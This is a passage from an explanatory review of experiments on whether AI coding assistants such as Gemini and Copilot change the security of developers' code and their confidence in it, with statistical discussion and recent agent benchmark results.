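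Looking back on the experiment in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (June 2026), Sandoval cautioned that it measured what the assistant added, and that code no worse than the control group's was not necessarily safe, because both groups wrote plenty of flaws. Sandoval also warned that programmers make so many mistakes in C, with or without an assistant, that these could hide a real difference between the groups. In a web application, where injection and login flaws are the main danger, Sandoval wrote that "the answer could flip".

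### A web application written with Gemini

Jost and colleagues had already tested a web application. They hired developers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and paid each $60. The participants came from 42 countries and had been programming for 6.5 years on average. Of the 159 in the final sample, 91 were mainly freelancers and 37 worked in industry, so they resembled working programmers more than the students in the New York and Stanford experiments did.

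Participants had to finish a small website with Flask, a Python toolkit for building web applications. Users of the site would register, log in, and add or delete links to their other pages. The instructions told everyone to pay attention to security and mentioned that users' pages would later become public. One group could use no AI, another only the free version of Gemini, and the third only the paid version. Each group had 53 people. Participants had two days and took about two and a half hours on average.

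The developers did not know that the experiment compared AI tools. In a pilot, one person had quit after learning that they would have to work without AI, so the researchers described the experiment as a study of programming in Flask.

Two researchers checked each solution for five flaws and gave a point for each one avoided:

- **Insecure password storage:** keeping passwords as plain text or scrambling them weakly, so that anyone who steals the database can recover them.
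- **SQL injection:** letting a user's input act as part of a database command.
- **Cross-site scripting:** showing text from one user in a way that makes another user's browser run it as code.
- **Cross-site request forgery:** carrying out a request that the user's browser sent but the user never intended.
- **Improper input validation:** accepting input without checking that it has the right form, such as a valid web address.

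Only working solutions received a score in the security analysis. There were 47 from the group without AI, 41 from the group with free Gemini and 50 from the group with paid Gemini.

| Group | Working solutions | Average security score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 of 53 | 1.81 |
| Free Gemini | 41 of 53 | 2.07 |
| Paid Gemini | 50 of 53 | 2.26 |

Solutions written with Gemini did better on average, but the typical solution in every group failed about three of the five checks. The score also counts all flaws equally, so storing passwords as plain text lowers it no more than failing to check a web address.

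### How to read a p-value of 0.077

Jost and colleagues adjusted for differences in experience, workload and confidence in security skills, and estimated the chance of passing a check at 36% without AI, 42% with free Gemini and 46% with paid Gemini. They reported no significant overall difference among the three groups (p = 0.077).

The difference between paid Gemini and no AI was close to statistical significance. Its p-value was 0.025 before correcting for comparisons between three pairs of groups, and 0.065 after. The corrected p-value for free Gemini against no AI was 0.37.

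Jost and colleagues ran a conventional significance test, which can miss a real difference, so these results do not show that Gemini makes no difference. Researchers often misread such tests. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after failing to find a significant difference.

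The confidence intervals are more informative because they can be read like a non-inferiority test. The odds of passing a check are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. For paid Gemini, the odds were 1.54 times those of the group without AI, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 2.25, so even the lower end is an improvement. For free Gemini, the ratio was 1.31, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.93. At the lower end, the chance of passing a check would fall from 36% to about 33%. The data are hard to reconcile with a large loss of security from either version, and they are compatible with a useful gain.

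These intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and they share a weakness with the New York experiment. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished because they had not followed their group's rule about AI, then left out the 21 solutions that didn't work, so the groups compared are no longer exactly those created by random assignment. Twelve of the 21 came from the group with free Gemini. If the people who wrote them were also weaker on security, leaving them out would have raised that group's score. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of which tools they had used.

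### Better password storage, but the same request forgery

Gemini's users did not improve evenly across the five flaws.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

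The clearest difference is in password storage. Nineteen of the 47 working solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of the 91 written with Gemini. Jost and colleagues reported no significance tests for individual flaws, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.008. This is below the threshold of 0.01 that a simple correction for testing five flaws gives, so the improvement is probably real.

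Some developers also said Gemini had helped them choose a hashing method, which scrambles a password so that the website can check it without storing the password itself. One said they had been about to write an SQL placeholder incorrectly when Gemini suggested the right form. But another participant said Gemini's first version of the registration and login code tried to store passwords as plain text.

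Request forgery flaws appeared in about 95% of solutions in every group. Request forgery works because a browser automatically sends a user's login cookie with requests to a website. If someone who is logged in to the links website visits an attacker's page in another tab, that page can make the browser send a request to delete one of the user's links. The request includes a valid cookie, so the website deletes the link. The usual defence is to put a secret token in the website's own forms and reject requests that lack it, since the attacker's page can't read the token.

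A developer who tests the delete button will find that it works with or without this defence. The task did not specify a token, and a developer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to ask Gemini for one.

### Gemini and programming experience

Jost and colleagues' main positive finding was that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. They concluded that Gemini could not fully substitute for programming experience. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because they give two figures for it. They first write that an increase of one standard deviation in experience, roughly five years, multiplies the odds of passing a check by 1.43. Later in the same paragraph they describe the increase in odds as 23%, which matches the 1.23 in their table of regression results.

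The 1.23 seems more likely to come from the final analysis. The figure in the text appears alongside an estimated pass rate of 30% at average experience, which is lower than the 36% to 46% estimated elsewhere for the three groups. Both figures are statistically significant, so the direction of the finding is the same whichever is right.

The comparison with Gemini is less clear than their conclusion suggests. In the same table, paid Gemini multiplies the odds by 1.54, while five extra years of programming multiply them by 1.23. Experience was statistically significant and Gemini was not, partly because the researchers corrected the Gemini comparisons for multiple testing and because each estimate has its own uncertainty. This difference in significance does not mean that experience had a larger effect. The researchers also did not assign experience at random, so developers with longer careers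 may have differed in other ways that made their code safer.

Security experience had no such benefit. Developers with some security training or work experience scored 1.95 on average, and those with none scored 2.20. The two groups scored almost the same without AI, but with paid Gemini, developers with security experience averaged 2.00 and those without it averaged 2.68.

Jost and colleagues suggest that people with security experience may have been overconfident and therefore less careful. Answers to their interview-style survey point to another possible explanation, that people who knew less relied more on Gemini's security advice. The evidence for both explanations is weak, because the two averages for paid Gemini come from only 19 and 31 people and the overall effect of security experience was not significant.

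### What the two experiments measured about confidence

The New York experiment provides no evidence about overconfidence because its exit questionnaire did not cover how secure the students thought their code was. The questions were about their studies and whether they had programmed in C, written a linked list or taken a class on data structures.

Jost and colleagues asked about confidence in three ways. One was a standard questionnaire on security self-efficacy, meaning how capable people feel of developing secure software in general. Self-efficacy differs from a self-rating because someone can feel capable in general and still doubt a particular solution. The groups had similar scores, and people who felt more capable did not write significantly more secure code.

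They also asked developers how much they trusted Gemini, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Trust in it to write secure code averaged 4.20 among users of the free version and 4.06 among users of the paid one, slightly below their general trust in it. The differences between versions could easily be due to chance, although two people said they trusted the paid version more because it cost money.

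In the question most relevant to overconfidence, developers rated the security of their own solution from 1 (not secure) to 7 (totally secure). They also rated how strongly they agreed that the solution worked correctly.

| Average self-rating, out of 7 | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution works correctly | 6.32 | 6.80 | 6.64 |
| The solution is secure | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |

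Developers were rightly less confident in the security of their code than in its function. Yet all three groups, including the one without AI, rated their security well above the middle of the scale, while their working solutions failed most of the security checks. Much of the overconfidence therefore had nothing to do with Gemini.

The ratings were about 0.2 points higher with Gemini. Jost and colleagues don't report a test of that difference or separate ratings for secure and insecure solutions. The missing breakdown matters less here because at least 93% of working solutions in each group had a request forgery flaw, so each group's average is close to the average among people who wrote insecure code. This suggests that any added overconfidence was small. Gemini users also avoided slightly more flaws, so they had some reason to rate their code higher.

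Forty-one participants explained their trust by saying that they could check Gemini's suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources. Another trusted the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Checking can only catch the flaws a developer thinks to look for, and only four participants mentioned protecting their website against request forgery. None listed this among the difficulties of the task.

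## Two experiments that measured confidence again

In the Gemini experiment, self-ratings of security rose slightly with the assistant, but so did the number of flaws developers avoided. Two other teams, at the University of Waterloo in Canada and in Adelaide in Australia, also asked developers to rate the security of their own code. In both experiments, everyone did one task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. This design suits questions about confidence because people who always rate themselves generously add one rating to each side of the comparison.

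### Two problems in C

The Stanford and New York teams had both built their own tools around an OpenAI model. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) tested the product that developers actually used. The researchers recruited 19 graduate students, 4 undergraduates and 2 professionals, most of whom had never used Copilot. Participants had an hour for each of two problems in C and could consult anything except other code-generating tools. The researchers told them, aloud and in writing, to write secure code.

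One problem was to write a function that signs a user in with an identifier and a password. The other was to write one that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. The transaction problem was harder. People spent an average of 43 minutes on it, compared with 27 on the sign-in problem, and made more security mistakes.

Two examiners checked each solution for a fixed list of vulnerability types, 11 for the sign-in and 12 for the transactions. The security score is the percentage of the list that a solution avoids:

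security score = 100 × (1 − types found ÷ types possible)

A sign-in function with two of the 11 types therefore scores 81.8. The researchers analysed only solutions that compiled and passed a basic test, which left 20 for the sign-in and 18 for the transactions.

| Problem | Median with Copilot | Median without | Average with Copilot | Average without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 0.44 |
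| Transactions (harder) | 54.2 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 0.36 |

Neither difference is close to statistical significance. Asare and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Copilot may help with security on harder problems. They speculate that people who struggle with a problem settle for any solution, secure or not, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as on easier problems.

The evidence for this is thin. The medians on the transaction problem differ by one and a half vulnerability types, and judging by the totals for each type, the comparison involved only ten solutions with Copilot and eight without. The whole difference in the averages comes from two of the twelve weaknesses. Path traversal, the flaw in Stanford's directory task, appeared in 4 of the 10 solutions with Copilot and 7 of the 8 without. Command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a command to the operating system,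 appeared in 5 of the 10 and 7 of the 8. A single careless step, such as putting an unchecked file name into a command that renames the file, can cause both flaws, so the result may depend on how a few people handled one file name.

Comparing each person's two scores does not help either. Of the 17 people with working solutions to both problems, 8 wrote more secure code with Copilot and 9 without it. But 15 of the 17 scored higher on the sign-in problem, so this split mostly reflects which problem each person did with Copilot.

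### Confidence on the harder problem

After each problem, participants rated the security of their solution from 1 (not secure) to 5 (totally secure). They chose 4 or 5 for security in 58% of cases and for correctness in 82%. Like Gemini's users, they were less confident about security than about correctness.

Many participants were still overconfident. All 38 working solutions contained at least one vulnerability, and 37 had a memory leak, meaning the program fails to release memory it no longer needs. An attacker can sometimes use a leak to exhaust a server's memory. Someone might reasonably rate their code 4 out of 5 if a leak were its only flaw, but 16 of the 18 transaction solutions also allowed SQL injection, which makes such a rating harder to justify.

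On the sign-in problem, the researchers saw no clear relationship between ratings and security scores. On the transaction problem, people with Copilot were generally more confident than people without it. This resembles the Stanford result, except that the solutions written with Copilot also scored higher, so the extra confidence may have reflected a real improvement in the code.

Participants' ratings may also have reflected how long they had struggled with the code. The median time was shorter with Copilot on both problems, and someone who has struggled with a function for most of an hour may doubt everything about it, including its security. Asare and colleagues plotted the ratings against the scores but reported no average ratings or significance test for confidence. Their experiment shows that people overrated their code with and without Copilot, but it gives no usable estimate of how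 much, if at all, Copilot increased their overconfidence.

### An encrypted connection and a Google login

The Adelaide experiment used professionals and a more recent version of Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 developers through the marketplace Freelancer, all with at least a year of experience in Java. They paid each developer 100 Australian dollars and allowed two hours for two tasks. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and offered a chat window and automatic fixes as well as completions. All participants could use the web and knew that the researchers would evaluate the code for security.

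The researchers recorded participants' screens and excluded five who broke the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task they were supposed to do alone. This is a stronger check than in the Gemini experiment, where Jost and colleagues had to trust what participants reported about their tools.

The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. A server identifies itself with a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular hostname, such as `mail.example.com`. The program has to check that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and also that the certificate names the server it meant to reach. Java's standard library makes the first check by default. For a basic encrypted connection, the developer has to turn on the second, for instance like this:

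```
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

None of the 44 participants included these lines. An attacker who owns `attacker.example` can get a genuine certificate for that name. If the attacker can also intercept the program's traffic, perhaps on a café's wireless network, they can answer in place of `mail.example.com` and present their own certificate. Without these lines, the program accepts the certificate because a trusted authority issued it, and sends its data, properly encrypted, to the attacker. Testing the program against the right server doesn't reveal the problem, because it connects with or without the check.

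The second task was to add a Google login to a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. The login uses OAuth, which lets a program access someone's data without learning their password. The program opens a Google page in the browser, where the user gives permission. Google then sends the browser back to the program with a code, which the program exchanges for an access token.

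The program should include a random value, called the state parameter, in its request and accept only a reply that contains the same value. Otherwise, an attacker can begin a login with their own Google account and trick the victim's browser into delivering the resulting code to the victim's program, which connects the program to the attacker's account. The victim would only see the wrong number if the program counts emails, but their files could end up with the attacker if it uploads documents. This attack is another form of the request forgery that almost everyone in the Gemini experiment overlooked, and none of the login programs that the examiners graded used the state parameter to prevent it.

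Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the login task, Copilot helped more people produce a working program (20 of 22, compared with 10 of 22 without it), and this difference was statistically significant. It also reduced the average time on that task from 62 minutes to 23.

Security hardly changed. The table gives the number of people, out of 22 in each condition, who made each mistake on the connection task.

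| Mistake on the connection task | No AI | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an outdated encryption standard or left the version open | 19 | 18 |
| Accepted every certificate | 2 | 1 |
| Did not check the hostname | 22 | 22 |

On the login task, the examiners found five kinds of mistake in programs written with and without Copilot, including the missing state parameter and secrets stored without encryption. A sixth kind, sending login data over an unencrypted connection, occurred in only two programs, both written without Copilot. No solution to either task was fully secure.

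### Who recognised that their code was insecure

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The table shows counts of their answers, converted from the percentages that Mousavi and colleagues published. Each task had 22 answers per condition.

| Answer | Connection, no AI | Connection, Copilot | Login, no AI | Login, Copilot | Both tasks, no AI | Both tasks, Copilot |
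|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 17 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 31 | 31 |
| Neutral | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

If only disagreement counts as recognition, 8 of 44 people (18%) recognised that their code was insecure when they worked without AI, and 3 of 44 (7%) did when they worked with Copilot. Overconfidence was common in both conditions, among professionals who knew that someone would check the security of their code. They also gave security little attention while using Copilot, since only two deliberately raised it in their prompts.

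Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on the self-ratings, although the drop from eight people to three looks like added overconfidence. Fisher's exact test on the combined counts, treating all 88 answers as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.20, so chance could easily explain the drop. An experiment would need roughly 130 answers in each condition, three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The result is consistent both with Copilot doing no harm and with it cutting the recognition rate by more than half.

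On the connection task, everyone finished and everyone's code was insecure. The recognition rate therefore covers all participants in both groups, which makes the comparison cleaner than Stanford's in one respect, because Copilot cannot have changed who was counted. Three people recognised the problem without AI, and one did with Copilot.

The login task is harder to interpret because more than half of the people without Copilot didn't get their program fully working. Someone whose login fails is unlikely to say they solved the task securely, whatever they think about state parameters. Five people without Copilot and two with it disagreed with the statement on this task, and some or all of that difference may come from unfinished programs. The examiners also graded security only for programs that worked or nearly worked, while the self-ratings cover all 22 people in each condition. A few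 of the eight and three who disagreed may therefore have been doubting code whose security nobody had assessed.

The comparison also depends on what the neutral answers mean. In each condition, 31 people said that their code was secure, so the conditions differ only in how the other 13 answered. Most of them disagreed in the condition without AI, while most chose the neutral answer in the Copilot condition. If "neutral" means "I don't know", as many people had doubts with Copilot as without it, but they held those doubts less firmly.

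How much this matters depends on what developers do when they are unsure. If they held back only code they believed was insecure, Copilot's users would let 41 of 44 insecure solutions through, compared with 36 without AI. If they also asked for a review whenever they were neutral, the number would be 31 in both conditions, and the apparent effect would disappear. The experiment did not ask participants to decide whether their code should go into use, so it cannot show which assumption is right.

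### The effect of a strict standard

"Fully secure" is a demanding standard, especially for the login task. A desktop program has to include its application secret on every user's computer, and a determined user can often extract it wherever the developer puts it. Mousavi and colleagues still counted storing the secret locally as a mistake. On the connection task, they also counted programs that didn't specify a version of the encryption standard, because those programs might use an old, unsafe one. Recent releases of Java disable the oldest versions by default, so some of those programs would have been safe on an up-to-date computer.

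A more lenient examiner could excuse those points but would still fail everyone on the connection task, because all 44 people left out the hostname check. Without that check, an attacker can defeat the purpose of the encrypted connection. The finding about the login task is more open to dispute, because the damage from a missing state parameter depends on what the program does.

A strict standard also treats people with very different code alike. Someone who used a current encryption standard and accepted only valid certificates, but forgot to check the hostname, fails along with someone who accepted every certificate. If both say they solved the task securely, both count as overconfident, although the first was much closer to the truth.

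None of the 38 working solutions in the Waterloo experiment would count as fully secure, yet their security scores ranged from 33 to 92. Classifying each solution only as secure or insecure would hide those differences. With graded scores, researchers can check whether people with more secure code are more confident, and on the sign-in problem they were not.

The high self-ratings in the published Adelaide results show that people misjudged their solutions, but not whether the same people would have been more confident about secure code. Every solution the examiners graded was insecure, so there were no self-ratings of secure solutions to compare.

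### Whether confidence separates good code from bad

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, though for correctness, not security. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written about the function's result. Each programmer judged whether ten assertions were right and rated their confidence in each judgment. The researchers balanced right and wrong assertions.

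One of the functions returns the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each number once. A wrong assertion for this function builds the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion compares it with two 1s and raises an error. A reader who tries only lists without repeated numbers will not notice the mistake.

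Programmers accepted 74% of the right assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they judged the wrong assertions about as accurately as they would have by tossing a coin. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. If half of the assertions in a project were wrong, about 41% of those they accepted would be wrong, and their stated confidence would be of little help in finding them.

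Explanations written by a language model did not improve accuracy overall. People who saw a poor explanation judged less accurately than people who saw an accurate one. They were also more confident than people who saw no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). A plausible but slightly wrong comment from an assistant may therefore make readers more confident without giving them more reason to be.

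Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to judge code they had not written, and the experiment included no assertions written by people. It shows that confidence can be a poor guide to AI-written code, but not that the same programmers would judge human-written code any better.

Another experiment changed how secure the code was and measured whether confidence changed too. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, compared two assistants that used the same language model. One offered ordinary completions. The other, HILDE, also highlighted places where the model could have made a significantly different choice, such as another function for scrambling passwords, and explained the alternatives. Eighteen people, nearly all of them students, did two programming tasks with each assistant. The researchers asked them for code they would be comfortable publishing, but did not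 tell them to focus on security.

Participants' code contained an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE, almost a third fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Their average confidence did not differ significantly, at 4.4 out of 5 with HILDE and 4.5 with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.8).

Anaya González and colleagues conclude that participants judged their solutions more accurately with HILDE. The gap between confidence and security narrowed, but only because the code improved. However, one participant who had used the ordinary assistant first wanted to lower their earlier rating after seeing HILDE's alternatives, which suggests they had not known what to doubt until then.

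These ratings are also imperfect evidence of overconfidence about security, because participants rated whether their solution was correct. Their solutions passed all the functional tests in 70 of 72 cases. If participants took "correct" to mean that the program worked, their high ratings were justified. The experiment also had no control group without AI, so it does not measure whether AI increased overconfidence.

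In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, most participants rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. They were rating AI in general, not a finished program, so the ratings cannot show whether they were overconfident about their own code. None of the experiments with self-ratings tested agents that carry out whole tasks.

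## Why the experiments disagree and how far they apply to current tools

The five experiments that compared developers with and without an assistant used different tools, tasks and participants, and any of these could explain why their results differ. The years below are when the results first appeared.

| Experiment | Year | Tool | Participants | Language | What participants heard about security | Effect on security | Effect on confidence |
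|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, Stanford | 2022 | Prompt panel, codex-davinci-002 | 47, mostly students | Python, JavaScript, C | The tasks were security-related | Worse on four of five tasks (p = 0.056 overall) | Higher on average, no test reported |
| Sandoval and colleagues, New York | 2022 | Imitation of Copilot, code-cushman-001 | 58 students | C | The study was about writing code | Severe flaws per line at most 10% higher | Not measured |
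| Asare and colleagues, Waterloo | 2023 | GitHub Copilot | 25, mostly students | C | Write secure code | No significant difference | Higher on the harder problem, no test reported |
| Jost and colleagues, Gemini | 2026 | Free and paid Gemini | 159, mostly freelancers | Python | Pay attention to security | Slightly better, not significant | About 0.2 points higher out of 7, no test reported |
| Mousavi and colleagues, Adelaide | 2026 | Copilot on GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Java | Examiners would judge security | No significant difference | No significant effect |

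Only the Stanford experiment points to a loss of security, so a good explanation has to identify how it differed from the other four. What participants were told about security doesn't explain the difference, because three of the teams that found no loss also told participants to expect security to matter.

### Model generation and programming language

The simplest explanation, that the models of 2022 wrote worse code, fits the two experiments from 2026 but not the one in New York. Students there used a model of the same generation, which Perry and colleagues describe as less powerful than the one they used.

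Model generation is a better explanation for the gap between the Stanford and Gemini results, because participants in both experiments could write code vulnerable to SQL injection. Those using the Stanford assistant did so more often than the control group, while those using Gemini did so less often. Newer models may be more likely to suggest prepared statements. But the tasks and languages also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the model's effect.

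Programming language does not seem to explain the disagreement. The Gemini experiment used Python, like three of the Stanford tasks, and found no loss of security. Some results do fit a difference between languages. Both experiments conducted entirely in C found no clear loss, and the C task was the only Stanford task on which the control group did not do better. But the Stanford assistant was so poor at C that nobody copied its output, so that task is little evidence of what happens when people use an assistant's C code.

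The type of flaw may matter more than the programming language. When Wu and colleagues tested six current agents, the agents produced code that was both working and secure in 30.0% of the C tasks, 29.8% of the Python tasks and 10.4% of the PHP tasks. They attribute much of the variation to the weaknesses they tested in each language. Nearly all the C tasks involved memory flaws, which the agents handled best.

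### Participants and time

Most of the Stanford participants were students, who might accept a bad suggestion more readily than professionals. But students also made up all or most of the participants in the New York and Waterloo experiments, which found no loss of security. The two experiments with working developers also found no loss, but they used newer tools, so comparing across experiments cannot separate the effect of the developer's experience from that of the model's quality. Separating them would take an experiment that used a single assistant and had enough students and professionals in both the assisted and unassisted groups.

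The Stanford study differs more clearly from the others in how little time participants had. They had two hours for six tasks and spent an average of 11 to 14 minutes on most of them. Participants had an hour per problem in the Waterloo study, two hours for two tasks in the Adelaide study, two days in the Gemini experiment and two weeks in the New York study. People in a hurry may accept code they would otherwise have checked.

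Still, the Stanford participants could leave early, and nobody has varied the time limit while keeping the assistant and tasks the same. In Adelaide, people with Copilot finished the connection task in an average of 14 minutes, about as quickly as the Stanford participants worked, and made no more mistakes than the control group. This is weak evidence against the time explanation, because almost everyone in the control group made the main mistakes, which left little room for the Copilot group to do worse.

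An experiment cannot show that an assistant makes a flaw more common if everyone makes it without the assistant. All 22 people who wrote the connection without Copilot left out the hostname check, so Copilot could only have improved that result or left it unchanged. Much the same applies to request forgery in the Gemini experiment and memory leaks in the Waterloo experiment, which were both nearly universal. These experiments could detect harm only through less common mistakes, so their null results are weaker evidence that assistants are harmless.

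### Grading only the code that works

Three of the teams compared security only among programs that worked or nearly worked, but an assistant also affects who finishes. On the Adelaide login task, 20 of 22 people produced working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. Random assignment made the two groups of 22 comparable, but the 20 and the 10 with working code are no longer comparable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in each group can finish the login without help, and that 6 of them write it securely. Copilot helps another 10 people finish, but only 1 of them writes secure code.

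| | Working programs | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Copilot | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| With Copilot | 20 | 7 | 13 | 35% |

Copilot appears to have made the code much less secure, even though the people who could finish without it wrote exactly the same code as before. The bias can also make Copilot look better than it is. This would happen if people in the control group finished by skipping security work, because their working programs would then be unusually insecure.

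Mousavi and colleagues included nearly working programs, so the real imbalance may have been smaller. The imbalance could not distort the share of secure programs, which was zero in both conditions. But Copilot's users produced twice as many working but insecure logins as the control group. Rates are the right comparison for whether Copilot makes a given program less secure, but a company worried about how much insecure code it will put into use also needs the number of insecure programs.

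Perry and colleagues, by contrast, kept answers without a security grade in the total, so a person who submitted nothing usable lowered the group's share of secure answers. This could have produced their result if people with the assistant had failed more often to submit usable code. Their published grades allow a check that counts only the answers that also worked correctly.

| Task | All answers, assistant | All answers, no assistant | Correct answers only, assistant | Correct answers only, no assistant |
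|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% secure | 43% secure | 7 of 22 (32%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Signing | 3% secure | 21% secure | 1 of 18 (6%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Directory | 12% secure | 29% secure | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| SQL | 36% secure | 50% secure | 8 of 17 (47%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

The control group still does better on all four tasks, and the gaps are wider, some slightly and others by a lot. The Stanford result therefore does not depend on having counted broken code. However, the new comparison has the same selection problem as the Adelaide one, and the control group's figure for the directory task comes from five people.

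### How large an effect 47 people can reveal

With 33 people in one group and 14 in the other, luck alone can produce a wide gap. If about half of each group writes secure code, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 33 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.31

The margin is 31 percentage points in either direction. It shrinks somewhat as the rates move towards 0% or 100%, but the four Stanford gaps in secure answers, of 14 to 22 points, all fall within it. The uneven split widened the margin only slightly, since two nearly equal groups would have had a margin of 29 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

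If an assistant lowered the share of secure answers from 60% to 40%, the drop would matter a great deal to any company, but an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

In an experiment this size, only observed gaps of around 31 points or more count as significant, so it would detect a true gap of 20 points only when chance made the gap look larger. The significant results would average about 40 points, twice the true effect. The most striking differences from small experiments are therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiments with more people.

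A few disputed grades can matter just as much. Perry and colleagues say in the text of their published paper that 7% of the control group, or one person, wrote SQL code vulnerable to injection, but their table of grades puts it at 21%, or three people. In the assistant group, 12 of 33 did. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in their test if the control group had one such answer, but nowhere near significant if it had three.

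The experiments that found no loss of security also have wide margins of error. On Waterloo's harder problem, the average security score was 6.7 points higher with Copilot, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points lower to 25 points higher. Jost and colleagues planned for 159 participants, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between their three groups. Only 138 solutions worked and entered the security analysis, and the differences they found were smaller than the study was designed to detect.

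Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but it is a less plausible explanation for the difference between the Stanford and paid Gemini results. In a regression across all the Stanford tasks, the assistant multiplied the odds of a good security grade by an estimated 0.53 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.02). For paid Gemini, the estimate was 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25). If both tools had the same true effect, estimates this far apart would occur less than one time in 100. This calculation is rough because the teams graded different things and the Stanford regression combines several answers from each person. Still, it suggests that the difference is not due to chance alone, and improvement in the models is likely part of the reason.

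### How often current agents write vulnerable code

In all five experiments, the developer still did much of the work. Students in New York wrote 60% of the lines themselves, and Gemini users reported adopting about 57% of its suggestions. Agents now write more of the code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work.

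The security of the finished code now depends more on what the model writes when the developer doesn't mention security. Even in the Adelaide experiment, only two people deliberately raised security with Copilot.

The broadest recent measurement is still the test by Wu and colleagues. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks, while the other five agents scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also one of the models tested. It ranked in the middle, so there is no sign that this gave it an advantage.

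The researchers deliberately made the test hard. For most tasks, they favoured vulnerabilities whose repairs touched many files and lines in large projects, so agents would probably do better on ordinary code. No human developers attempted the tasks, so the rates cannot be used to judge whether agents do worse than people.

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested newer models and found that success depended heavily on the surrounding code. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which that code contained the same kind of flaw the agent might introduce.

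In one task, the secure version of a neighbouring file checked that a value was within bounds before using it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the file and included the same check in its own code. When the researchers removed the check from the neighbouring file, the agent left it out of its own code too.

Across all 20 tasks, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were secure when the similar code was secure, and 42% when it was insecure. The average drop for five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. The same tendency appeared in the 2021 test of Copilot, with a single function placed in the file, and five years of better models have not removed it.

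The 91% and the 25.1% measure different things. Sun and colleagues counted an attempt as secure if the project compiled and one recorded attack failed, whereas Wu and colleagues ran several functional tests and attacks on most tasks. For the same reason, comparing either figure with the 40% of programs found vulnerable in the 2021 test would not show a trend. Sun and colleagues report, citing earlier benchmarks, that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities but still a considerable number.

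The findings of the five experiments therefore apply unevenly to current tools. Their estimates of how much an assistant changes security are for particular tools, most of which developers no longer use in the same form. But developers were overconfident even without AI, so that overconfidence does not depend on the model, and working code gives them no sign of a hidden flaw whichever model they use. No study has measured whether agents add to this overconfidence.

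### Fewer flaws that are harder to suspect

Current agents avoid some kinds of flaw far more often than others. The rates below, from Wu and colleagues, combine all six agents.

| Kind of flaw | What the code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory it has reserved | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Keep file access and uploads within limits | 24.3% |
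| Injection | Keep input from acting as commands | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Rebuild stored objects without running hostile ones | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject input that should not be accepted | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact addresses an attacker chooses | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data the user should not see | 0.7% |

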